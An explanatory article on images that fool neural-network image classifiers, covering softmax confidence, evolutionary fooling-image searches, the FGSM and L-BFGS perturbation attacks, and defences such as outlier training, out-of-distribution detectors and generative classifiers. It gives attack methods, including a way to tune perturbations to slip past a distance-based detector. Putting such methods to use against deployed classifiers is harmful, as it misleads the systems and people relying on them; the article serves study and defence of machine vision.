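# Images that fool neural-network classifiers, and what they show about missing context in machine vision

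## What does an image classifier compute, and what counts as fooling it?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "lion", "school bus" or "remote control", and outputs the label with the highest score. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. They label ordinary photographs well, but they also fail in ways that look very strange to people. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a change almost too small to see could switch a network's label for a photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented patterns that were unrecognisable to people but that a network labelled as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence.

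A common explanation for both findings is that these networks match patterns and ignore context. This explanation is hard to assess without knowing what a classifier computes and which of several things "context" means.

### From pixels to scores

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A typical input is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Each number ranges from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The classifier receives no other information, such as a caption, a second photograph or a record of where the camera stood.

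The first layer of a typical network consists of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, that the program slides across the picture. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 0 over an even grey patch, because the products cancel, and 3 over a boundary with black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right. This filter detects one kind of vertical edge anywhere in the picture. The second layer runs filters over the first layer's results, and each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, so later layers can respond to fur, stitching or a grid of buttons. A pattern like these, visible within a small area of the image, is a *local feature*.

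Networks built this way are called convolutional. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) introduced the network that made this design dominant, usually called AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. AlexNet has 60 million adjustable numbers and five convolutional layers, followed by layers that combine results from the whole picture. Some of the convolutional layers feed a pooling step, which keeps the largest result in each small neighbourhood and drops its exact position. A newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the picture into patches and attaches a code for each patch's position. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024) explain in *Position* that the transformer's central mechanism can relate distant patches. Either design can in principle represent how the parts of an object fit together, but a trained network may not do so.

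The program learns its filters from photographs that people have labelled; engineers don't write them. It starts with random weights. For each photograph, it computes its output, measures the error, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and changes all the weights slightly. It goes through the whole set of photographs many times.

Most experiments on fooling classifiers use one of three datasets. MNIST has 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures in ten classes, from airplanes to frogs, each stored as 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet used in competitions has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. AlexNet's first choice was wrong for 39.7 per cent of ImageNet test photographs, which was a large advance in 2012.

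### Why some label always comes out on top

The last layer produces one raw score per label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares of 100 per cent. With raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₙ, the share of label i is

exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose there are three labels, lion, bus and starfish, with scores 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and they add up to 158.5. Dividing each by that total gives 93.6 per cent for lion, 4.7 for bus and 1.7 for starfish. The share of the winning label is the classifier's *confidence*.

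During training, the error is usually the negative logarithm of the share that went to the correct label. Here the error is 0.07 if the picture shows a lion and 4.07 if it shows a starfish. The larger error leads to a much larger change in the weights.

The softmax formula depends only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 105, 102 and 101 would give exactly the same shares as 5, 2 and 1. Each extra point multiplies a label's share relative to its rivals by 2.7. According to *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), the complaint that softmax favours one class even when its raw score barely beats the next is almost as old as softmax itself. Confidence can also rise with no new evidence for the winner. If lion stays at 5 and the other two scores fall to −1 and −2, lion's share rises from 93.6 to 99.7 per cent. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, suspected that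 many fooling images work partly by lowering the rival scores.

The shares must also add up to 100. A classifier with no label for "none of these" has to divide the whole amount among lion, bus and starfish even when the picture shows a teapot. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, the classifier labeled a photograph of rocks as a baseball.

This does not by itself force high confidence. A classifier with 1,000 labels could give each one 0.1 per cent, and a user could then discard any answer below some threshold. Bendale and Boult tested thresholds and found that they helped only a little, because few unfamiliar inputs produce such an even spread. They also did not think an extra label for "other" would solve the problem, since nobody can collect training examples of everything not on the list.

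Requiring a classifier to divide 100 per cent among a fixed list of labels makes it easier to fool, but most of the errors remain without that rule. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of pure random noise and counted an error whenever any digit got more than 50 per cent. With softmax, which imposes the rule, the network erred on 98.35 per cent of the images, at an average confidence of 92.8 per cent. When they replaced softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, which could all have been near zero, the error rate fell to 68 per cent, with an average confidence of 87.9 per cent on the mistakes.

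### Telling labels apart, and knowing what images look like

A deeper explanation starts from what the network learns. A *discriminative* model learns p(y | X), the probability of label y given image X. In practice it learns boundaries between classes, such as lions and buses. A *generative* model learns p(y, X), the probability of the label and the image occurring together, which equals p(y | X) × p(X). The extra factor, p(X), is the probability of the image itself. A generative model could therefore register that television static is a very improbable photograph, while a discriminative model only has to place the static on one side of a boundary. Most models built for prediction are discriminative, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025).

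The leading hypothesis of Nguyen and his co-authors was that the region a discriminative model assigns to "lion" may be much larger than the region real lion photographs occupy. An artificial image can then sit deep inside the assigned region, far from both its boundary and any real lion photograph. They suggested that a generative model might avoid this problem by lowering its confidence when p(X), the probability of the input image, is low. They could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet.

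Goodfellow and colleagues tried a generative model on MNIST. It mislabelled 97.5 per cent of the digits they had altered to fool it, and they concluded that being generative is not enough by itself. This result weakens the proposal from Nguyen and his co-authors but does not fully settle it, because the proposal was about images that look like nothing, and the altered digits still look like digits.

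### Kinds of fooling

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an *adversarial example* as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake. NIST uses a narrower definition, in which the example must resemble an original sample, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) similarly requires a small change to a real input. The broader definition is more useful because it includes images that didn't start as photographs.

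*Fooling images* contain no object that people can recognise, but a classifier still confidently labels them as an object. The name comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, though Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the idea was older, since researchers had long worried about a "rubbish class" of inputs that belong to no category.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, calculated change to an ordinary picture that alters the classifier's label but not the label a person would give, as when a classifier labels a panda a "gibbon". Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect, because the pixel values have to change in the right combination. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

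A change usually counts as small if it stays within a *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single pixel value may change. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary 8-bit image has steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a budget of 2/255 lets each of the 150,528 numbers go up or down by as much as two steps. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that there is no good reason for a classifier to react to changes smaller than one step, since the image format discards them. Szegedy's team had instead measured the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. That measure allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same.

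An *adversarial patch* is a visible pattern, printed or pasted, that covers one area of the picture and can be as garish as the attacker likes. Tom Brown of Google, who worked on a patch that makes classifiers output "toaster", explained in Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* that a traditional attack changes every pixel slightly, while a patch changes only the pixels inside its own small circle. The patch turned out to work best when it was very conspicuous.

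Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, they have the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel affects each score. In a *black-box* attack, they can at most submit pictures and see the model's output, which may include confidence scores or only the top label. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a *gray-box* attack, they have partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

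An attacker who lacks this access can instead train a substitute model, make adversarial examples against it, and try them on the target. This relies on *transfer*, which occurs when an image made against one model also fools another. Szegedy and his co-authors observed transfer from the start, even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, but its success varied widely. Across six small digit classifiers, images made against one caused errors in another at rates from 2 to 87 per cent.

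The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers add perturbed images with their correct labels to the training data. They measure its success by *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks within a given perturbation budget. A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without that budget.

Research on fooling classifiers began before the work on photographs. NIST traces forerunners to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown how to get messages past simple spam filters. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed much the same method as Szegedy's team. Szegedy's paper showed for the first time that deep image networks, then highly regarded in the field, had the weakness too.

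OpenAI compares adversarial examples to optical illusions for machines. A human optical illusion is an image that looks different from reality because of quirks in how the brain processes what the eyes take in. For example, *Fooling You, Fooling Me*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the rotating snakes illusion, in which still circles appear to spin.

### Three meanings of context

Researchers define "context" in many ways. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 240 papers and found definitions ranging from the time of day to any information beyond the local features of an image. Three meanings need separating before anyone can say that a classifier lacks context.

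The first is *part arrangement*, how an object's parts are positioned relative to one another. Tomaszewska and Biecek give the example of a table with all four legs attached to the same side, which has all the parts of a table but would fall over.

*Scene context* is the background and the other objects in the picture. The review *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* reports that people recognise a car on a road more easily than a car on a lake, and that a surrounding scene can make an otherwise unidentifiable object recognisable.

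*Wider knowledge* is information from outside the picture, such as other views of the object, what happened a moment earlier, and what is usual in the world. Someone told that a photograph was taken on a city street knows before looking not to expect a lion. In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) describe human vision as filling its gaps from both current surroundings and accumulated knowledge.

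The literature does not always separate an object's parts from its surroundings. Jamali and colleagues, for example, count both a monitor's own parts and the keyboard next to it as "local context". The difference matters for fooling because a network could rely heavily on keyboards to find monitors without using how a monitor's parts fit together.

Quartz's *There's a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world*, an article about a 3D-printed turtle that Google's software labelled a gun, states the diagnosis plainly. It says that people combine context with previous experience, whereas networks "simply learn to recognize complex patterns in images". Its example of such a pattern is the shape of a cat together with the details of its fur. A shape is an arrangement of parts, so even this account implies that networks use some context in the first sense.

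Each meaning of "context" makes the diagnosis a different claim. If classifiers ignore how parts are arranged, scrambling an object should hardly lower their confidence. If they ignore the scene, changing the background should make no difference. They lack some wider knowledge by design, since a program that receives one still photograph has no second view or earlier moment, but 1.3 million training photographs contain a good deal of information about which things usually appear together. A classifier might also lack context in any of these senses and still be fooled for some other reason, so the diagnosis holds only if supplying the missing context would stop the fooling or make it much harder.

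## How can a classifier be nearly certain that patterned noise is a lion?

A classifier computes its confidence as a number, so anyone who can read that number can search for images that make it large. Nguyen and colleagues did this with an evolutionary algorithm, a method that makes small random changes, keeps the best results and repeats. They ran it on a version of AlexNet whose first choice was wrong for 42.6 per cent of ImageNet test photographs, and on LeNet, a small network that misread 0.94 per cent of handwritten digits. They had hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures, and had not set out to fool either network.

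### The search and its two kinds of image

The algorithm, MAP-Elites, works on all the labels at once. It keeps an archive of one image per label (1,000 for ImageNet), storing the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that label. At each step the program picks an image from the archive at random, alters it at random and runs the result through the classifier. If the altered image scores higher for any label than the image stored for that label, it replaces the stored image. An altered "lizard" image can therefore become the new best "starfish". The search is a black-box attack that uses only the network's confidence scores.

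The researchers stored images in two ways. In the direct encoding, the program stored each pixel value as a separate number. It started from random static and changed the numbers independently. Each number started with a 10 per cent chance of being changed, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations, or rounds of the search.

In the indirect encoding, the program stores a formula that draws the picture. The formula is a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and returns a colour. It is built from simple functions. For example, a sine wave applied to the vertical position gives stripes that repeat from top to bottom, and a bell curve applied to the horizontal position makes the left and right halves mirror each other. A single change to the formula can alter the whole picture, so CPPN images have regular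 patterns, while directly encoded images look like static. CPPNs can also draw recognisable things. On a website called PicBreeder, people had bred such images by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label often fitted the name the breeder had given the image.

Within 50 generations, the direct encoding produced static that LeNet labelled as each digit from 0 to 9 with 99.99 per cent confidence. The CPPN encoding reached the same confidence in a few generations. Its images did not look like digits either, though those labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars and those labelled 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half.

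ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59 per cent, although 45 labels had an image that reached at least 99 per cent. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's confidence on 50,000 real photographs. The median was 60.3 per cent for all the photographs and 86.7 per cent for those the network labelled correctly, so it was about as confident in the patterned images as in photographs it labelled correctly.

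The CPPN search did worst on dogs and cats, and Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The network may have learned these animals more thoroughly because ImageNet has so many photographs of them. ImageNet also divides them into many breeds, so an image that scores high for "Japanese spaniel" tends to score high for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and softmax splits the confidence between them.

An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how its confidence in "lion" would respond to a small change in each pixel, rather than changing pixels at random. The calculation is the same one used to adjust weights during training. *Gradient ascent* moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, recalculates and repeats. The researchers started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and reached 99.99 per cent confidence with mostly unrecognisable images.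 Adding a penalty for extreme pixel values made the images easier to recognise and lowered the average confidence to 98.6 per cent.

### What the patterned images contain

Many of the CPPN images contain features associated with their label. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. People who know the label can often see the connection. The search only had to find features that separate one label from the other 999, so it could succeed without adding the rest of the object. The blue in the starfish image comes from the scene rather than the animal, so AlexNet seems to have been fooled partly by responding to a very crude form of scene context.

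Many images also repeat one element many times. CPPNs tend to produce repetition, so this could have been a side effect of the encoding. To check, the researchers removed some of the copies by hand and ran the images through the network again. In many cases the confidence fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. The researchers concluded that such networks tend to learn low-level and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. If a network had learned how a fox's parts fit together, it should have been less confident about an image with many pairs of fox ears.

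This is weak evidence that AlexNet neglected part arrangement, because the drops were small and the search had already selected these images for high confidence. The test shows that AlexNet can confidently label an image whose parts are impossibly arranged. It could still have used part arrangement in ordinary photographs, which would need separate experiments to test.

Some of the patterns also fooled networks they were not evolved on, so they were not just accidents of one network's training. When the researchers trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, images evolved on one copy received the same top label from the other 64.4 per cent of the time. But both copies gave at least 99 per cent confidence to only 6.1 per cent of the images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, the top labels matched for 17.3 per cent of images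 in one direction and 20.7 per cent in the other. With 1,000 labels, chance agreement would be about 0.1 per cent. When the search used the average confidence of three networks, it still found images with at least 90 per cent average confidence for 231 labels after 4,000 generations.

### Newer networks and nearly black images

Later networks label photographs far more accurately than AlexNet. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches on AlexNet, the deeper convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They first used the original search lengths, about 2,000 trial images per label for CPPN images and 8,000 for directly encoded ones, and then allowed 50,000 per label for both types. They also tried a simpler method of their own, SPOOF. It starts from a black image, picks one pixel and one of its three colour values at random, sets that value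 at random, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target label rises.

| Median confidence in the target label (per cent) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN images, original length | 90.8 | 51.6 | 79.5 |
| CPPN images, 50,000 trials per label | 99.2 | 81.8 | 92.4 |
| Directly encoded images, original length | 25.9 | 28.7 | 95.1 |
| Directly encoded images, 50,000 trials per label | 99.9 | 79.5 | 99.5 |
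| SPOOF, 50,000 trials per label | 96.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |

The longer runs show that static seemed a weak attack on ImageNet networks in 2014 mostly because the search stopped too early. The vision transformer, whose design makes it easy to relate distant parts of a picture, was the easiest of the three to fool with static and with SPOOF, so being able to represent how parts are arranged evidently did not protect it.

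SPOOF's images are still almost entirely black when they fool the classifier, with between 1 and 4 per cent of their pixels changed. A person can't point to any stitching or buttons in them. Matching local features reasonably explains the CPPN images, but it explains SPOOF's images much less well.

### Confidence far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that these searches succeed because a label's region extends far beyond its training photographs. Training does not shrink the region because the training set contains no static, so labeling static as a lion never counts as an error. Other researchers have tried to measure how large these regions are.

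Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for many networks confidence actually rises towards 100 per cent with distance. Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLU, a step that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Apart from these switches at zero and similar ones in pooling, such a network only multiplies and adds. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region the raw score of label k follows a simple formula,

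score of k = vₖ·x + aₖ

where x is the list of pixel values, vₖ is a list of slopes (one per pixel value) and aₖ is a constant.

Now multiply every pixel value by a growing number t. The input moves away in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it, so the moving input can never return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the share of the winning label k is

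1 / [1 + Σ exp(t(vⱼ − vₖ)·x + aⱼ − aₖ)]

where the sum runs over all the other labels j. Label k wins because vₖ·x is the largest of the products, so (vⱼ − vₖ)·x is negative for every rival. As t grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the share approaches 100 per cent.

The earlier scores of 5, 2 and 1 for lion, bus and starfish gave lion 93.6 per cent. If the constants are zero, doubling the pixel values doubles the scores to 10, 4 and 2, and lion's share rises to about 99.7 per cent. Tripling the original pixel values raises it to 99.99 per cent, even though the image contains no new evidence of a lion.

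The theorem holds for almost every starting direction, provided that no two labels have identical slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues considered a very weak requirement. More importantly, it needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. They therefore tested what happens within that range. They multiplied random noise until a network reached 99.9 per cent confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a digit network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. Then they cut every value back into the permitted range. On each of four datasets, ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95 per cent confidence to at least 98.7 per cent of these images.

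Two common corrections cannot remove the effect. *Temperature scaling* divides all the raw scores by a fixed number before softmax, but a larger t cancels the division. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help because the answers here have high confidence. A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each of its scores is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to a training image and γ is a positive constant. Far from all the training images, every term is close to zero, so the scores, and therefore the shares, are nearly equal. The paper describes proving something similar for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

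The proof does not depend on what the network has learned. Even a ReLU network that perfectly represented how an object's parts are arranged would become certain about sufficiently extreme inputs, so missing context cannot be the whole explanation. The theorem does not fully explain the problem either, because vision transformers are also easy to fool, and they are not made of linear pieces as ReLU networks are.

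### Retraining with a "fooling" label

Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a label for fooling images. They applied it to images that had fooled the first network, trained a new network on the original dataset plus these images, and ran the CPPN search again.

Retraining with fooling images added to the training set failed to protect digit classifiers. Repeating the process produced a series of 15 networks, and by the last one fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence in new fooling images dropped to 72.5 per cent for the fourth network but was 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth.

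Adding a class for fooling images seemed to work on ImageNet. With 9,000 fooling images in that class, the network's median confidence in such images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, and its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed the same. The researchers suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. They then gave the retrained network 70 recognisable CPPN images from PicBreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, because it had learned to spot the style of CPPN images, whether or not they show anything.

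Learning one style of fooling image gives little protection against an attacker who uses another. Gupta and colleagues also tried the remedy, with 10,000 training images in the extra class. For ResNet-50 it nearly stopped the directly encoded images, whose median confidence dropped from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. But SPOOF still reached 97 per cent or more on all three retrained networks when its trials per label were raised from 50,000 to 150,000. Even the CPPN images stayed effective, with a median of 84 per cent on AlexNet. The remedy appeared to work much better in 2014, but that team trained the whole network, whereas Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer and left the filters unchanged. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against retraining the last layer than against training the whole network.

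### Training for low confidence on outliers

Another approach keeps the original labels and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly across them when an image fits none. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised confident answers to them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing pixel values by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then penalised that confidence.

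CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so a classifier's confidence in its top label cannot fall below 10 per cent. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5 per cent on plain noise and 100 per cent on noise that an attacker had adjusted. Training on plain noise reduced confidence to 10 per cent on plain noise, but only to 98.5 per cent on adjusted noise. A stronger version of this training reduced the figures to 10 and 11.2 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on real photographs. The improvement did not extend to photographs of unfamiliar things that resemble the training images. On CIFAR-100, which has similar small pictures in other categories, average confidence was 76.4 per cent both before and after the stronger training.

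*Outlier exposure* uses real photographs of other things in place of noise. Researchers are still revising the method, and *AOE* (2026) changes the labels given to the outliers during training. In its larger experiments, the classifier is trained to recognize 200 ImageNet categories, and the other 800 supply the outliers. The test images are textures and photographs of further categories, so good results on them do not show that the method would withstand a search for fooling images. *HALO* (2025) does consider attackers. In its two-dimensional toy example, training with outliers separated familiar from unfamiliar points perfectly until an attacker moved them. The separation survived such attacks only when training included attacks on both the familiar data and the outliers.

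Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that outlier exposure can solve the problem. Uncertainty about which label fits an image is different from the image being unlike the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be unsure about a blurred animal even though the picture resembles its training images, and it may confidently label an aeroplane that happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. They argue that encouraging uncertainty on selected outliers doesn't fix this mismatch, and neither does adding a class for unseen things.

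### Declining to answer

A classifier could also be paired with a detector that withholds the answer when an image looks unfamiliar, an approach called *out-of-distribution detection*. The simplest detector rejects any image for which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, which Bendale and Boult had found to be of little help. Newer detectors use the classifier's raw scores, or measure how far the network's internal results for an image are from those for training images. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar photographs, then report its miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts.

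Miss rates are still high when the unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that, for ResNet-50, a confidence threshold missed on average 51.5 per cent of clearly different images, such as textures, and a method called SCALE missed 16.5 per cent. SCALE missed 59.8 per cent of photographs of categories close to those the network was trained on. For another ImageNet classifier, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that a confidence threshold missed 74.5 per cent of images in one difficult set of nearby categories, and a newer method called GEN missed 68.6 per cent.

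A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make a better detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76 per cent, the level of the standard version, and then declined slightly as newer training recipes raised accuracy further. SCALE was among the detectors that declined most. No detector was best for every version.

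The argument from Li and colleagues helps explain these failures. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal results for the two overlapped. A detector based on distance scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing the detector's threshold cannot help, because the network does not represent the difference. It lacks the wider knowledge that lets someone who has seen dogs notice at once that the picture shows something else. Image-and-language models, whose training covers a much wider range of things, may do better. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average miss rate of 4.3 per cent with such a model, on images from clearly different categories.

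All of these tests use images that nobody designed to get past a detector. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested images designed for that purpose. He started from photographs that a network labelled correctly and changed them as much as possible without changing the network's label, until they looked like coloured noise. In a pilot with only five people, participants recognised about 8 per cent of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, while the network still gave the original label with almost 100 per cent confidence.

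Detectors based on confidence or raw scores flagged none of these images. A detector based on distance flagged all of them on a ResNet-18, but only 43 to 50 per cent on a small vision transformer. Borji then added a small distance penalty to the attacker's search to account for the detector. Detection on the ResNet-18 fell to zero, and at least 99 per cent of the images kept their label. The attacker did not need the detector's exact settings, because a second detector fitted on separate data failed in the same way. Abstaining can therefore catch some unusual images that arise by accident, but so far it offers little protection against an attacker who expects it.

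### Would a generative model notice?

Nguyen and colleagues hoped that a generative model could lower its confidence in a label when the image was improbable. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) describes a version of this idea. A generative classifier computes p(image | label), the probability of the image given each label. These values don't have to add up to 100 per cent, so they can all be low when an image fits no label, and two can be high when it fits two labels. An ordinary classifier's probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so it could give two labels 50 per cent each in either case.

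The weak point is the estimate of probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured probability in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value in an image. Fewer bits mean a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits and the house numbers only 2.39. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, that gap makes a typical house-number photograph roughly 2^3,300 times as probable under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

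Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and so did other pairs of datasets. For example, a model trained on clothing pictures gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. For a simplified form of Glow, the researchers could explain the gap partly by the average and spread of the pixel values, which have little to do with what a picture shows. If plain images tend to get high likelihoods, SPOOF's nearly black images might easily pass a check based on likelihood.

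One response is to reject images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this on small batches of images and found cases where it fails. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR pictures overlapped so closely with those of new faces that no threshold could reliably separate them. The overlap was smaller for two other kinds of model, so the problem depends partly on the model.

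By 2023, generative models could handle the kind of images that had been out of reach in 2014. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned text-to-image models into classifiers. For a model such as Imagen, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, the method has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. Have the model remove the noise once for each label, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
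3. Choose the label whose reconstruction is closest to the original image.

Researchers tested generative classifiers, including Imagen, on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When Imagen's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 99 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people and 21 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. On 17 sets of distorted or stylised images, Imagen averaged 71 per cent accuracy and ResNet-50 averaged 56, though a very large discriminative model reached 80. Imagen may not prefer shape mainly because it is generative. When the researchers trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, it chose shape over texture 78 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on the distorted sets dropped to 43 per cent.

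These results weaken the claim that image models can only match textures, but they don't show that generative classifiers would reject fooling images. None of the 17 sets contains images from a search for confident mistakes. The method also picks the label with the best reconstruction, however poor that reconstruction is, so it would still assign a label to static. Rejecting static would require a threshold on the likelihood, and Nalisnick and colleagues had shown that such thresholds can be very unreliable. The classifier is also slow, because it must make at least one reconstruction per label, and Jaini and colleagues did not regard it as practical.

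More recently, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers cope better than discriminative ones with realistic shifts between training and test images. They do less well against adversarial perturbations. Diao and Hong's *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports that models combining classification and generation are far less robust than adversarially trained networks, and proposes merging the two methods. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) built classifiers on top of image generators. These gained some robustness with little computation, but remained less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the generator only helps with training, partly by supplying extra images, and an adversarially trained discriminative network still does the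 classifying.

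## How can a change too small to notice turn a panda into a gibbon?

A fooling image does not have to look like anything, but an adversarial perturbation has to leave a photograph looking the same to people. Szegedy and colleagues found such perturbations by searching for the smallest change that works. Given a picture x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves this problem:

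minimise the length of r, such that f(x + r) = l and every value in x + r stays between 0 and 1

An exact answer is generally too hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it. They combined the two aims into a single quantity,

c × (size of r) + (the classifier's error on x + r if l were the correct label)

and used a standard optimisation routine, L-BFGS, to make it as small as possible. The constant c sets how heavily a large change counts against the solution. They adjusted c until the altered picture received the label l.

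AlexNet labelled a series of photographs as ostriches after they had been altered to produce that label. The typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, calculated changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0 per cent, while random noise with a typical size of 1 left it at 51 per cent, even though people could hardly read the digits.

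### A single step along the gradient

The L-BFGS search is slow because it needs many rounds of computation for each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one round is often enough. Like gradient ascent on fooling images, their method uses the *gradient*, which here has one number for each pixel value. The number is positive if raising the pixel value would raise the error on the correct label, and negative if lowering it would.

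Suppose the error responds to each pixel value in a straight line. The total rise in error is then the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient number times the change. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by raising a value by the full ε wherever the gradient is positive and lowering it by ε wherever the gradient is negative. This is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

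x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label and ∇ₓJ is the gradient. The sign function turns every positive number into +1 and every negative number into −1. Even a pixel with a tiny gradient changes by the full ε, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and leaving one unchanged wouldn't let the attacker change another by more.

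The best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The pattern of changes does not contain a hidden gibbon, since GoogLeNet's top label for the pattern alone was "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2 per cent confidence.

KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that the change to the panda applies to the 32-bit numbers inside the program and is too small to alter the picture's 8-bit version. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would therefore erase the attack. Later experiments mostly use limits of 4/255 or 8/255, which allow changes large enough to survive saving.

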